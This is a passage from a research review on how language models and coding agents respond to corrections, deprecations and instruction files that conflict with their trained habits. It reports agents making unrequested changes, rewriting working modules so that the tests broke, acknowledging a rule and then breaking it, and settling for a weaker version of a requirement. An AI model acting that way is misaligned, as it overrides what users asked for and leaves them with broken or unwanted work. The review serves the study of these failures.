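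But a program needs many correct answers, while a factual test needs only one. If ten calls were independent, GPT-5.5's 98% for a statement that stands alone would give it about an 85% chance of getting all ten right, and its 71% for well-known facts in a conversation would give it about a 3% chance.

In most factual tests, the statement is also right next to the question. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the two. The share of answers from context fell by 39 points in the smallest base version of Ministral 3 and by 28 in Qwen3-4B, but rose by 64 in Pythia-2.8B. True statements about other countries' capitals lowered the share in nearly all the Pythia models. In a coding session, a correction may be thousands of tokens back, with many similar calls in between, so distance could weaken its effect considerably. This needs testing on each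 model, since Pythia showed the opposite result.

A factual question also repeats the words of the statement it follows, which may help the heads find that statement. But a request for a regression function doesn't mention least squares or `torch.lstsq`. By the time the model has written `torch.`, the text around it may resemble the existing code far more than the correction. None of these studies tested these possibilities. The detailed evidence about heads comes from small models answering questions about capitals, although researchers have also probed and steered models on code prompts.

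Finally, some measurements cover only the first token of an answer. Du and colleagues used the next-token distribution as a stand-in for the whole answer, and *Where Knowledge Collides* checked only the first token of answers about its invented people. The first token is enough to tell Warsaw from London, but not to check a call such as `torch.linalg.lstsq`, because the model can write the new function name and still put the arguments in the old order.

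## Experiments that contradict the model's habits in code

Other researchers have tested such conflicts in code by describing a change to a programming language or library in the prompt and then asking for a program. Some changes are invented, such as a Python without one of its basic functions, and others come from the release notes of real libraries.

### Python with altered rules

Python lets a program swap the names of its built-in functions. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used this to contradict models' habits without explaining the change. They took 1,000 functions from public GitHub projects and put a line above each that swapped two built-in functions, as in this made-up example.

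```python
max, min = min, max

def largest(values):
    "Return the largest value"
    return min(values)    # correct here, because the names have swapped
```

They then compared the probabilities of two completions: the original function body, which the swap had made wrong, and the same body with the two names exchanged. All the models compared, including versions of GPT-3, Codex and Meta's OPT, gave the wrong body the higher probability every time. Larger OPT and GPT-3 models preferred the wrong body more strongly. Models specialised in code showed no such trend, and the larger of two Codex models had a weaker preference for the wrong body than the smaller.

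The researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude models 10% to 18% of the time. In a few manual trials, they gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 hints over several turns, but neither completed the code correctly. These trials resemble a user correcting a model in a chat, though there were too few to give a rate. The main test differs from such a correction because the model had to work out the change from one line of code, whereas a user would state it in words.

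In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked models to write in ThonPy, an invented language, and told them it was identical to Python except that list positions start at 1 instead of 0. On the 53 problems where the difference matters, GPT-4's share of correct programs fell from 82.5% to 40.5%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 68.9% to 25.1%.

To check that the models had understood the rule, Wu and colleagues asked for the results of simple expressions such as `"qrstu"[4]`. GPT-4 got 78% right under the new rule and 95% under the usual one. Such errors could explain most of its drop. If a program contains three such expressions, GPT-4 would get all three right about 48% of the time. Multiplying that by 82.5% gives 39%, close to the 40.5% observed. GPT-3.5 passed the check only 21% of the time, so it may barely have understood the rule.

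Wu and colleagues tested worked examples in arithmetic but not in code. GPT-4's accuracy at adding numbers in base 9 rose from 39% with the rule alone to 88% with sixteen examples. However, a single example lowered its accuracy in base 11 from 57% to 26%.

Stronger models still had trouble in later experiments with altered rules. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the formal rules of a small C-like language and asked them to predict the final values of a program's variables. One variant swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added, and another replaced the operators with rare symbols. The best models reached up to 90% accuracy under the normal rules, but accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points with altered rules and more complex programs.

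The rare symbols act as a control, since models are unlikely to have learned another meaning for them in training. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, used both swapped operators and unfamiliar symbols in a simpler task, where a model only has to tell whether a program runs or fails and which rule it breaks. For example, when `*` and `/` swap meanings, `6 * 0` becomes a division by zero. The open coding models they tested did badly with both variants, especially the swapped operators. Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on what they learned in training. The poor results with unfamiliar symbols suggest that some of the failures come instead from difficulty in applying formal rules at all. Both studies ask models to predict what a program does, not to write one.

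### Invented deprecations

Bae and colleagues tested ordinary code writing. They gave Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters short Python problems from two standard collections and recorded each answer. They then picked a function or operator from that answer and put an invented change in front of the same problem. There were three kinds:

- Function deprecation: a function that the model had used no longer exists.
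- Function replacement: a new function does exactly the same job, so that `new_sorted`, for instance, replaces `sorted`.
- Operator deprecation: an operator such as `+` no longer exists.

A randomly chosen opening presented the change as a fact about Python, as news about the latest version, or as a rule of an imaginary language similar to Python. The published results pool the three openings. Separate results would have been useful, because there is some reason to doubt that Python has dropped `+` but no reason to doubt the rules of an imaginary language.

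Bae and colleagues call an answer parametric if it keeps the old form and conflicting if it does what the prompt asked. For replacements, they also use a class called "other" for answers that contain both functions or neither. These shares combine the correct and incorrect answers in their appendix.

| Invented change | Model | Parametric | Conflicting | Other: both functions | Other: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
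| Function deprecation | 1B | 94.9% | 5.1% | n/a | n/a |
| Function deprecation | 3B | 84.4% | 15.6% | n/a | n/a |
| Function deprecation | 8B | 82.6% | 17.4% | n/a | n/a |
| Function replacement | 1B | 83.3% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Function replacement | 3B | 75.8% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Function replacement | 8B | 52.2% | 25.7% | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Operator deprecation | 1B | 94.7% | 5.3% | n/a | n/a |
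| Operator deprecation | 3B | 91.9% | 8.1% | n/a | n/a |
| Operator deprecation | 8B | 89.4% | 10.6% | n/a | n/a |

Even these low rates may overstate compliance for the two kinds of deprecation. An answer counts as following the prompt whenever the old function is missing, even if the model just happened to solve the problem differently the second time. Bae and colleagues did not measure how often the old function disappears when the prompt stays the same. Replacements are a cleaner test because a model is very unlikely to write `new_sorted` by chance.

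They also suggest that naming a replacement may do more harm than good, because fewer answers both followed the prompt and passed the tests. That share fell for the two smaller models, but for the 8B model it was 14.1% with and without a replacement, and the model followed the prompt more often when it had one. The scoring also made it harder for answers containing both `sorted` and `new_sorted` to count as correct. They had to pass the tests both in normal Python, where `new_sorted` does not exist, and in a version where `sorted` raises an error, and none did. Some of these answers may have been reasonable attempts to define the missing function using the old one.

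### Larger models and stored knowledge

In Bae and colleagues' code task, the larger models followed the prompt more often than the smaller ones. They write in their summary that larger models keep more closely to stored knowledge, which is true of their factual questions. When the prompt gave a false capital, the 1B model repeated it 48% of the time, the 3B model 8% and the 8B model less than 1%.

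The difference probably comes from how well the small model had learned the material. It may not have learned many capitals well, but Python's built-in functions and operators appear very often in the training data of all three models. With code, the larger models' main advantage would then be following instructions better.

Making the false statements sound more official did not make the models accept them more often. The 1B model accepted a false capital 48% of the time when the prompt stated it plainly, 17% when the prompt said the country's president had announced it, and 4% when the prompt presented it as recent news. The 8B model's rate never exceeded 2.4%. By contrast, four of the five newer models that Jeripity Venkata tested accepted a plain false statement almost every time. Llama 3's resistance to correction on capitals is therefore not typical of current models, and its resistance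 on code may not be either.

### Probes and steering

Bae and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict inside the models. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict something about a model from its internal vector at one layer. Each probe used the vector for the first token of the reply to predict whether the answer came from stored knowledge or from the prompt.

Probes trained on some code problems and tested on others were almost always right. In the 3B model, they were right every time from layer 4 onwards. But the task may have been easier than it seems, because the code data consisted of 234 conflicting and 234 true statements. A probe could do well by detecting a phrase such as "deprecated and removed" in the prompt, whatever the model went on to write.

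A harder test is to train the probe on factual questions and apply it to code. Across the 76 layers of the three models, most results were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The exceptions include four neighbouring layers of the 8B model, with accuracies of 56%, 63%, 80.65% and 73%. The 80.65% reported in the paper's abstract is the best of the 76 results. A more flexible type of probe scored 50% at the layer that gave 80.65%, and one layer of the 3B model scored 28%, so the signal there was reversed. Four good layers in a row are unlikely to be chance alone, but they come from a single model. Bae and colleagues conclude that the models mostly do not represent conflict in a general way, and that a more general representation begins to appear in the larger ones.

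They then tried steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations to change its answer. They built the vector s from the probe:

> s = ((u − v) · θ) θ / ‖θ‖

Here u is the average activation on prompts with a conflict, v is the average on prompts without one, and θ is the probe's list of weights. Adding s should push the model towards stored knowledge, and subtracting s should push it towards the prompt.

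Subtracting the vector changed only 6% to 24% of the code answers that had not followed the prompt, depending on the model and the set of problems. When the vector came from factual questions, steering the 8B model towards the prompt worked in 9% of cases, and steering it towards stored knowledge worked in 25%. Together these give 12.6%, which Bae and colleagues describe in their abstract as an improvement over a random baseline. Their results table gives 12.6% as the success rate itself and lists no baseline. A baseline matters because almost any disturbance could make a model drop a particular function. Bae and colleagues also checked only which functions appeared, so the steered code may not have worked.

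### 270 real library updates

Users usually correct a model about real changes. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 updates from the release notes of eight Python libraries, using only versions released after December 2023. SciPy supplied 118 of them. The updates included 45 deprecations, where the library had dropped or advised against a function and recommended another; 128 modifications, where a function's name, parameters or return type had changed; and 97 additions of new functions.

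The eleven models, all trained on data from no later than 2023, were three sizes each of DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama, four smaller models derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini. Each had to write a short example showing how to use the updated function. In one condition, the prompt contained only a brief notice, for example that `scipy.histogram` had been removed from SciPy's main namespace and that `numpy.histogram` should be used instead. In the other, it also contained the function's documentation, with its signature, parameters and notes.

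Ashik and colleagues used two measures. The adoption rate is the share of outputs that used at least part of the update, even if wrongly. The executable rate is the share of those outputs that ran without an error in the right version of the library. Documentation raised the average adoption rate from 74.64% to 92.87% and the executable rate from 42.55% to 66.36%. The table shows averages over the eleven models, and its last column comes from a prompt that also asked for reasoning and a self-check.

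| Kind of change | Adopted, notice only | Adopted, with documentation | Ran, notice only | Ran, with documentation | Ran, with reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | 59% | 95% | 46% | 77% | 79% |
| Modification | 77% | 87% | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| Addition | 88% | 97% | 38% | 64% | 75% |

The executable rate leaves out outputs that ignored the update, so it overstates how well the models did. According to the published counts, when the prompt contained only the notice, about 34% of all outputs both adopted the update and ran. With documentation the share was about 58%, and with reasoning and a self-check it was 67%.

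A notice without documentation was a weak correction for some models, even when it named the replacement function. CodeLlama's 7B and 13B versions used the recommended function in only 20% and 16% of deprecation cases, compared with 87% and 89% with documentation. The notice already named the function, so the documentation probably helped by repeating the name and showing the function in use. In LibEvoBench, an even shorter hint, a comment with the version number, barely changed accuracy.

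Modifications were the hardest kind of change. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a familiar function conflict most strongly with what the model has learned, so the model keeps the old parameters. The higher adoption rate for additions, which have no old call for the model to return to, fits that explanation. Scoring may also have contributed, because when only an optional parameter has changed, an example that leaves it out can be valid code and still count as ignoring the update.

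Adding documentation to the notice sometimes reduced the number of working examples a model produced for the 128 modified functions. GPT-4o mini's total fell from 94 to 87, and CodeLlama-13B's fell from 44 to 17. The cause has not been established in either case.

When given documentation, GPT-4o mini did best overall, with an adoption rate of 98.6% and an executable rate of 76.6%. Among the other families, DeepSeek-Coder adopted updates about as often as CodeLlama and the DeepSeek-R1 models, but its code ran more often (76%, against 62% and 60%). Larger models within a family usually adopted more updates, but the DeepSeek-R1 family was the only one whose larger models also produced steadily more runnable code, and only for modifications. The largest model in each open family ran in a compressed form to save memory, which may have hidden some of the benefit of size.

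### Reasoning first and checking afterwards

Ashik and colleagues also tested two additions to the prompt with documentation. The first was chain of thought, in which the model analyses the notice and the documentation before writing any code. To this they added self-reflection, in which the model uses a checklist to check that the old function is absent, the new one has all its required parameters, no arguments are invented and the code can run. If a check fails, the model should rewrite the code.

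Chain of thought alone raised the executable rate from 66.4% to 67.9%, and adding self-reflection raised it to 73.9%. The total gain was 7.5 percentage points, or 11.33% in relative terms, which is the figure Ashik and colleagues report. The gain was about 10 points for modifications and 11 for additions, but less than 2 for deprecations. The adoption rate hardly changed because it was already high. The two techniques therefore mainly helped models use the new function properly, and did less to make them choose it.

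The study tested self-reflection only in combination with chain of thought, so it does not show how much self-reflection achieves on its own. It is also unclear how much checking the models did, because the instruction asked for only the final code, which left little room to write a draft and revise it. The checklist may have helped partly by stating the requirements more clearly. Similarly, in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an instruction to keep a named service worked better than a general ban.

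### Reversion and misuse

A model that fails after a notice of a change may have gone back to the old call (reversion) or accepted the change but used the new function wrongly (misuse). Ashik and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort by cause all the failures that remained under their best prompt, which combined documentation, reasoning and self-check. The counts for each cause below are approximate because they are calculated from the reported percentages.

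| Outcome | Outputs | Share of all 2,970 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the update and ran | 1,994 | 67.1% |
| Adopted it, failed for an unrelated reason such as a syntax error | 374 | 12.6% |
| Adopted it, wrong parameters | 208 | 7.0% |
| Adopted it, false assumptions about how the function behaves | 125 | 4.2% |
| Adopted it, missing setup or unsuitable context | 74 | 2.5% |
| Left the update out | 82 | 2.8% |
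| Used only the old API | 32 | 1.1% |
| Mixed old and new | 24 | 0.8% |
| Invented a function, or other | 57 | 1.9% |

Only 195 outputs ignored the update, and 16.4% of those used only the old API, so clear reversion made up about 1% of all outputs and about 3% of failures. For deprecations, which are closest to the `torch.lstsq` example, 3 of 495 outputs failed to adopt the replacement, and two of those contained both the old and new functions.

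The true rate of reversion is probably higher, because errors counted in other categories can also be reversions. When a function has been modified, omitting the update can mean writing the call exactly as it was before the change. Wrong parameters may be old parameters, as with the reversed arguments of `torch.linalg.lstsq`, but Ashik and colleagues did not separate old parameters from invented ones. If every omission, mixture and wrong parameter were a reversion, the share would be about 12%, an upper limit for these categories that is surely too high.

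Some omissions are harmless. When asked to demonstrate `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy added in 2024, GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. This shows the model's habit, but the code still finds the unique values.

The sorting is also imprecise. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 outputs by hand and found that in 8.6% of them, GPT-5 mini had misjudged whether the output adopted the update. That error rate is higher than the share of outputs it judged to have ignored the update (6.6%), so the figure of 195 could be far from correct. In a hand check of 50 failures, GPT-5 mini named the right cause in 90%.

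Even a reversion rate of 1.1% per call would give a 42% chance of at least one reversion in a session of 50 independent calls.

### A notice before the task and a correction after a mistake

The results for Llama 3 and the eleven models are very different, and differences between the tasks explain much of the gap. Bae and colleagues told models that familiar parts of Python had disappeared, then asked them to re-solve a problem they had just solved using those parts. Ashik and colleagues described believable changes and asked for an example of the updated function, so the request itself pointed to the new call. An ordinary request, such as one for a regression script, doesn't point to the new call.

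Some of the 270 updates may not have contradicted anything the models had learned. Additions have no old version to contradict, and Ashik and colleagues note that 27 of the 45 deprecation cases predate December 2023. For those 27, the models may already have learned the recommended function in training, which would make it easier to adopt.

Code can also run without an error and still be wrong. If A and B are square matrices of the same size, `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)` runs but solves a different problem from `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`. Some of the 1,994 successes may therefore be wrong in ways that only a test with known answers would catch.

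No one appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on models released in 2026. GPT-4o mini adopted nearly every update when it had the documentation, so newer models would probably do at least as well on single examples. Neither experiment tests how a model behaves later in a session, because every prompt stated the change before the model had made a mistake, and the model answered only once. Bae and colleagues list conversations with several turns as future work.

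*GitChameleon* comes closer because it gave models the error from their own failed code, but each problem ended with the repair. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) includes a second message telling the model that its answer was wrong. However, the study's changes to the code, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, do not alter the program's behaviour. The second message therefore tests whether a model can repair a wrong prediction when the code follows Python's usual rules.

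## What coding agents do with users' corrections and written instructions

Unlike a model that answers a single prompt, a coding agent works through many steps. It usually gets a correction only after making the mistake, and it may have to apply that correction again in a later task.

### How often users push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who use Entire, an open-source tool that records what a coding agent does and links each session to the resulting commits. The developers had agreed to publish these records in their GitHub repositories. By September 2026 the collection covered more than 700 repositories and 229,000 user prompts, and about 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code.

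In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, about half of all turns in total. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%. Pushback could be a correction, a rejection such as "undo that", or a report that the code did not work. A language model classified each prompt using the conversation before it.

The figure for pushback is rough, partly because the correction label also covers users who change their minds and ask for something new. On 79 of 100 prompts labelled by two people, the classifier agreed with them about whether the user was pushing back. If it was wrong about a fifth of all prompts, the true rate could be anywhere between about 25% and 67%. Developers publish a session only along with a commit, so the collection also misses sessions whose results they threw away entirely.

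The rate does not distinguish a user who corrects ten different mistakes from one who makes the same correction ten times. In one published session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation parameter although the user corrected it repeatedly. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to the agent's failure to check its assumptions before editing, although it looks like a stubborn habit from outside.

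### Failures to follow instructions at Meta

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) counted failures to follow instructions more directly, in the logs of a coding assistant that thousands of Meta's developers use. They read hundreds of sessions that users had marked "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories. They then used a language model to look for the same problems in about 42,800 trajectories (records of an agent's steps) from five weeks of use.

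It found at least one problem in 29.2% of trajectories. The most common was failing to follow instructions (16.0% of all trajectories), followed by repeated tool errors (14.0%), unrequested changes (6.6%) and loops (5.2%). Failing to follow instructions includes ignoring the user's feedback, but also leaving out a detail or explaining too much, so relapses after a correction make up an unknown part of the 16.0%. Opus 4.5, the newer and larger of two Claude models, failed to follow instructions in 13.2% of trajectories, compared with 18.7% for Sonnet 4.5.

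Wink automatically corrects coding agents as they work. A second model inspects the agent's trajectory at fixed intervals, and when it detects a problem, the software inserts guidance into the agent's context. A model acting as judge found that the agent recovered in 90.9% of trajectories with a single intervention. The rate was 87.8% for failures to follow instructions and unrequested changes combined. In trajectories with several interventions, the overall recovery rate was 79.1%.

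These recovery rates have no comparison group, and some agents recovered before the guidance arrived. In a separate experiment, Nanda and colleagues ran the detector on some trajectories without guiding the agents. It flagged a problem in 18.6% of inspections without guidance and 15.1% with it. This reduction is real but much smaller than a 90% recovery rate suggests.

They also sorted a sample of the failed recoveries by hand, and in 37% of them the agent had ignored the guidance. If that share held for all failed recoveries, agents ignored the guidance in about 3% of the trajectories with one intervention and 8% of those with several. Agents therefore seldom seem to openly ignore a correction they have just received. But the judge looked only at the next 15 steps, so it would have missed any later relapse.

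Logs like these are poor evidence about causes because each one records a single run, without the controls needed to attribute a failure to a training prior. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, attributes 4.3% of failures to context loss, in which the agent does not carry forward an earlier constraint and, for example, goes back to a previous interface style. This category could cover cases where the constraint had dropped out of the context and cases where the model still received it. For another 26.9% of failures, the analysts could not determine a cause from the conversation.

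### Having a correction and acting on it

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested agents that had access to the user's past corrections. They started with 32 transcripts, each about a million tokens long, of one person's work with coding agents over roughly two months, and extracted 142 records in which the agent had done something the user's correction ruled out.

They turned 19 of the records into test tasks, choosing recurring complaints and leaving out duplicates. The tasks contain 29 checks on cleaning up, workflow and style. One task came from a user's complaint, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." The task did not mention this preference, and the agent passed only if its final reply or files complied with it. The rules and memories came from the other 123 records. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

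| What the agent received | Checks passed | Odds of passing, relative to no rules |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% | 1 |
| Up to five past corrections found by Mem0, a memory tool | 42.5% | 1.6 |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% | 2.6 |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% | 2.5 |
| The relevant rules with explicit criteria, checked during the work | 70.1% | 5.1 |

Having the rule in the context helped, but the agents still failed nearly half of the checks. Reducing the list to the relevant rules made no difference. (If each model did each task once, there were 174 results per condition, so one percentage point is about two results.) The memory tool did worse than the written rules, perhaps partly because it did not always find the right correction.

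In the last condition, the rules specified when they applied and what counted as a violation, and a checker compared the agent's work with those criteria. The 16-point gain may come from either change. The absolute figures would also differ for another user, since the checks come from things that had already annoyed this user more than once.

### How much a training prior can explain

Agents failed 45% of the checks when every rule was in their context. Trained habits could explain at most that 45%, and probably less, because several other causes would produce the same failures.

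Zhou and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged a correction, or repeated the rule in their plan, and then broke it. These agents had clearly received the rule, so a missing correction cannot explain the failure, and a misunderstanding is less likely. They also describe agents that recognised the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. That is a conflict between goals, which could happen even when the rule doesn't conflict with a trained habit.

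Timing may matter as well. An agent has to apply a rule about debug files at the very end, possibly hundreds of steps after reading it, and nothing in the last steps reminds it of the rule. With an outdated call, by contrast, the habit produces specific wrong text just when the rule applies. The results on cleanup and workflow therefore do not transfer directly to `torch.lstsq` or mocks.

Without any rules, the agents already passed 31.6% of the checks, so the average odds against the desired behaviour were only about 2 to 1. If habit is the only obstacle, a rule should overcome such weak odds more than 55% of the time. But the average may be misleading, because if agents always passed a third of the checks and never passed the rest, the habits behind the failures could be strong.

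*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that the agent decides a weaker version of a requirement is good enough. In its example, an agent had to add a function that repairs the failed fields of a data record and preserves the others. The agent considered a design that did this but chose one that could overwrite the good fields, and it failed two of 69 tests. Asking the agent to review its work may not help, because it still has the reason it used to accept the weaker version. The paper proposes having the agent report its choice in the role of an advisor before it writes any code. In the example, the final program then passed all 69 tests. A similar weakness may limit the self-checks that helped models with library updates in single prompts.

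Checking during the work removed about a third of the failures that remained when agents had the relevant rules (16 of 46 points). The agents could evidently follow many of these rules once a checker pointed to a specific violation. This result is consistent with a training prior, since a second correction adds to the first, but also with forgetfulness or a low standard.

### Turning a correction into a check

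Zhou and colleagues prepared the rules for the diagnostic beforehand. Their full system, also called TellOnce, learns rules from conversation without changing the model's weights. For example, a user might write, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed."

1. A language model reads the message alone and decides whether it might contain a lasting requirement. When in doubt, it assumes that it does.
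2. Another call reads the recent part of the session and lists what the user rejected, what they accepted and what should change in future. It has to support each item with an exact quotation from the user.
3. The system compares the result with its existing rules and then reuses, revises, replaces or adds one. A request that applies to "this refactor only" creates no rule, while the same request for "this project" does. If the scope stays unclear, the system stores nothing.
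4. It tries to write a check for the rule, stating when the rule applies, what evidence the check needs and what counts as a violation. A few simple requirements, such as a word limit, get an ordinary program. Most others need a language model as judge. A clear rule without a reliable check remains as advice.
5. The system invents three to nine test cases for the check, some of which comply and some of which do not. A separate call labels them without seeing the expected answers, and the system then runs the check on each. Any disagreement sends the check back for revision, up to three times.
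6. In later tasks, a model selects the rules that apply and the agent receives them as text. Checks can run before an action, after a change to a file and before the final reply. A failed check blocks the action or leads to a request for revision. The agent gets at most three such requests per user message and can appeal once if it has evidence.

For example, an agent might edit a file and keep a line that retries a connection, but delete the comment explaining that an old proxy closes idle connections. The check compares the new file with the text the agent read earlier and reports that the reason for the retry is missing. If the earlier text was not recorded, the check returns "unknown" and the agent continues.

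The system would probably also need a language model to judge whether a reply obeys a ban on `torch.lstsq`. A text search would find the call, but the system's three kinds of program check can only require certain fields in a reply, limit its length, or compare a value with a required one.

### Results on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole process with three simulated users who had different preferences. During a learning phase, each user corrected the agent when it violated one of their preferences. The researchers then froze what the system had learned and gave the agent new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, in which agents answer questions and produce files while their information changes, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena.

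The table gives the share of answers that broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the best of the three other memory systems tested.

| Tasks | Model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules, as text only | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
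| Travel planning | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel planning | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Travel planning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

On travel planning, well-written rules produced nearly all of the improvement, and the checks added at most 2.7 points. On ClawArena, checking and repair cut violations by another 15 or 16 points, but the agents still broke a preference in more than a third of their answers. Task scores barely changed.

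One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote and ran the checks, and scored the final answers. It scored without knowing which method had produced each answer, but if it made the same mistakes in checking and scoring, the two would tend to agree, which would favour TellOnce. In a comparison with five real researchers, the simulated user was good at deciding when to make a correction but identified the researcher's actual complaint in only 67% of cases.

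None of this tested programming habits. On SWE-Together, a set of coding tasks based on real sessions, the researchers measured solution quality, not compliance with earlier corrections. Feedback from 60 earlier tasks raised both models' first-answer scores by less than two points. After the full conversation about each task, the gain was 0.6 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Separate tests of the system's components show where corrections can get lost before they reach the agent. The system captured the meaning, scope and conditions of 105 out of 120 lasting instructions. It selected 93% of the rules relevant to a task when 47 rules were stored, but only 80% when 497 were stored. Multiplying the capture and selection rates suggests that around 82% of corrections would reach the agent from the small collection and 70% from the large one, though the two rates come from different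 test sets. An even smaller share of rules got working checks. Of 31 rules, the system correctly judged that 19 couldn't be checked from the evidence it could observe, and it produced a fully working check for 8 of the other 12.

### Instruction files that outweigh the code

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found that outdated written rules do a good deal of harm, which would be unlikely if trained habits or the surrounding code usually overrode such rules. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently followed one set of conventions and the instruction file specified another. The instruction file was CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, whose text the agent receives at the start of a session. For instance, the file might require `print` for status messages while every module used Python's logging library. Claude Code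 with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project.

The new code matched the instruction file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the two in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working modules to fit the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

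The researchers then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever code and documentation disagreed and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices matching the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, Codex CLI stopped rewriting modules, and the tests passed in every run. This agrees with the factual experiments, in which telling a model which source to trust had the largest effect.

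Xu and Wu designed the projects so that a match with the agents' defaults could not by itself explain why the agents followed the stale instructions. For each of 16 kinds of choice, the file required one convention in about half of the projects and the opposite convention in the rest. An agent that always wrote its default would have matched the file only about half of the time. Even if the agents followed the file every time it agreed with their defaults, they must also have followed it about 80% of the time when it did not.

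The two exceptions were the handling of money and of configuration, where Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices. These two kinds of choice account for at least about half of all its departures from the file. One possible reason is a strong default. Another is that new code may not work with the rest of the program if it stores amounts of money differently. Results for each direction would separate these explanations, but the paper gives results only for each kind of choice.

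Xu and Wu attribute the overall result to how the text reaches the model. The agent software presents the instruction file as an instruction and the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot take control. This preference also comes from training, but it favours a source of text rather than a form of code. The experiment does not isolate this effect, though, because a model that gave more weight to explicit statements than to examples would behave the same way, with or without the added sentence. Presenting the same rule once as an instruction and once as tool output would test the explanation.

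The agents in this study followed written rules far more often than the 55% in the TellOnce diagnostic, probably for several reasons. Each rule applied as the agent wrote the relevant line, and the models were fluent in both conventions. The TellOnce checks came from corrections that an agent had already violated, and some concerned things to do at the end of a task. The two studies also used different models. One short unattended task shows that a single line of instruction can outweigh several modules of contradictory code, but not whether the agent would keep following the file through a long session.

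When an agent goes back to an old convention, the instruction file may be the source. A user can correct the agent in conversation, start a new session, and get the old convention again because the file still contains it. Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, but for 13 days a file in its repository still had instructions for agents to write for version 18. In one survey that Xu and Wu cite, 73.8% of such files in 441 company repositories had never changed after their first commit.

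### Edits that the user makes

A user can also correct an agent by changing the code directly. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user's change is wrong. The researchers gave nine models 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs with tests. When the agent reached the relevant code, the software inserted a small, plausible edit that conflicted with the task, along with a message from a simulated user. The software could do this up to three times. The researchers had checked that most of the edits would make the tests fail even when combined with the correct repair.

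The average share of solved tasks fell from 74.2% to 66.5%. The loss was 1.3 points for GPT-5.5, 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder. Tan and colleagues then examined runs in which a model failed a task after the edit that it had solved without the edit. In 63.3% of these failures, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end of the run.

That percentage covers only failures. In most runs the agents solved the task, which generally required them to undo or work around the edit. A surviving edit also doesn't prove that the agent deferred to the user, because the agent may not have noticed it. When the software made the edit without any message, all four models in that comparison did worse, by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Sending the message without making the edit had little effect.

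The models also failed in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro and two MiniMax models left the conflicting code in place in more than 70% of their failures. Opus 4.8 did so in 17.2% of its failures, and more often replaced the edit with a wrong repair of its own. Models that revised or removed the edit more often tended to lose less.

As a control, the researchers also inserted small edits that pointed towards the right solution. Across seven models, these edits changed the share of solved tasks by only 0.1 percentage points, while conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2 points. Interruption alone therefore did not cause the loss. The control does not show whether the agents kept the helpful edits, because they could have solved the tasks without them.

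## Methods that change the model's weights or its choice of tokens

Written rules, with or without runtime checks, add text to the model's context without changing the model. Other methods change the model itself or the way software picks its tokens. Model editing and unlearning change the weights so that the new call is more likely than the old one before anyone corrects the model. Context-aware decoding increases the effect of a correction on token probabilities without changing the weights.

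### Editing a replacement into the weights

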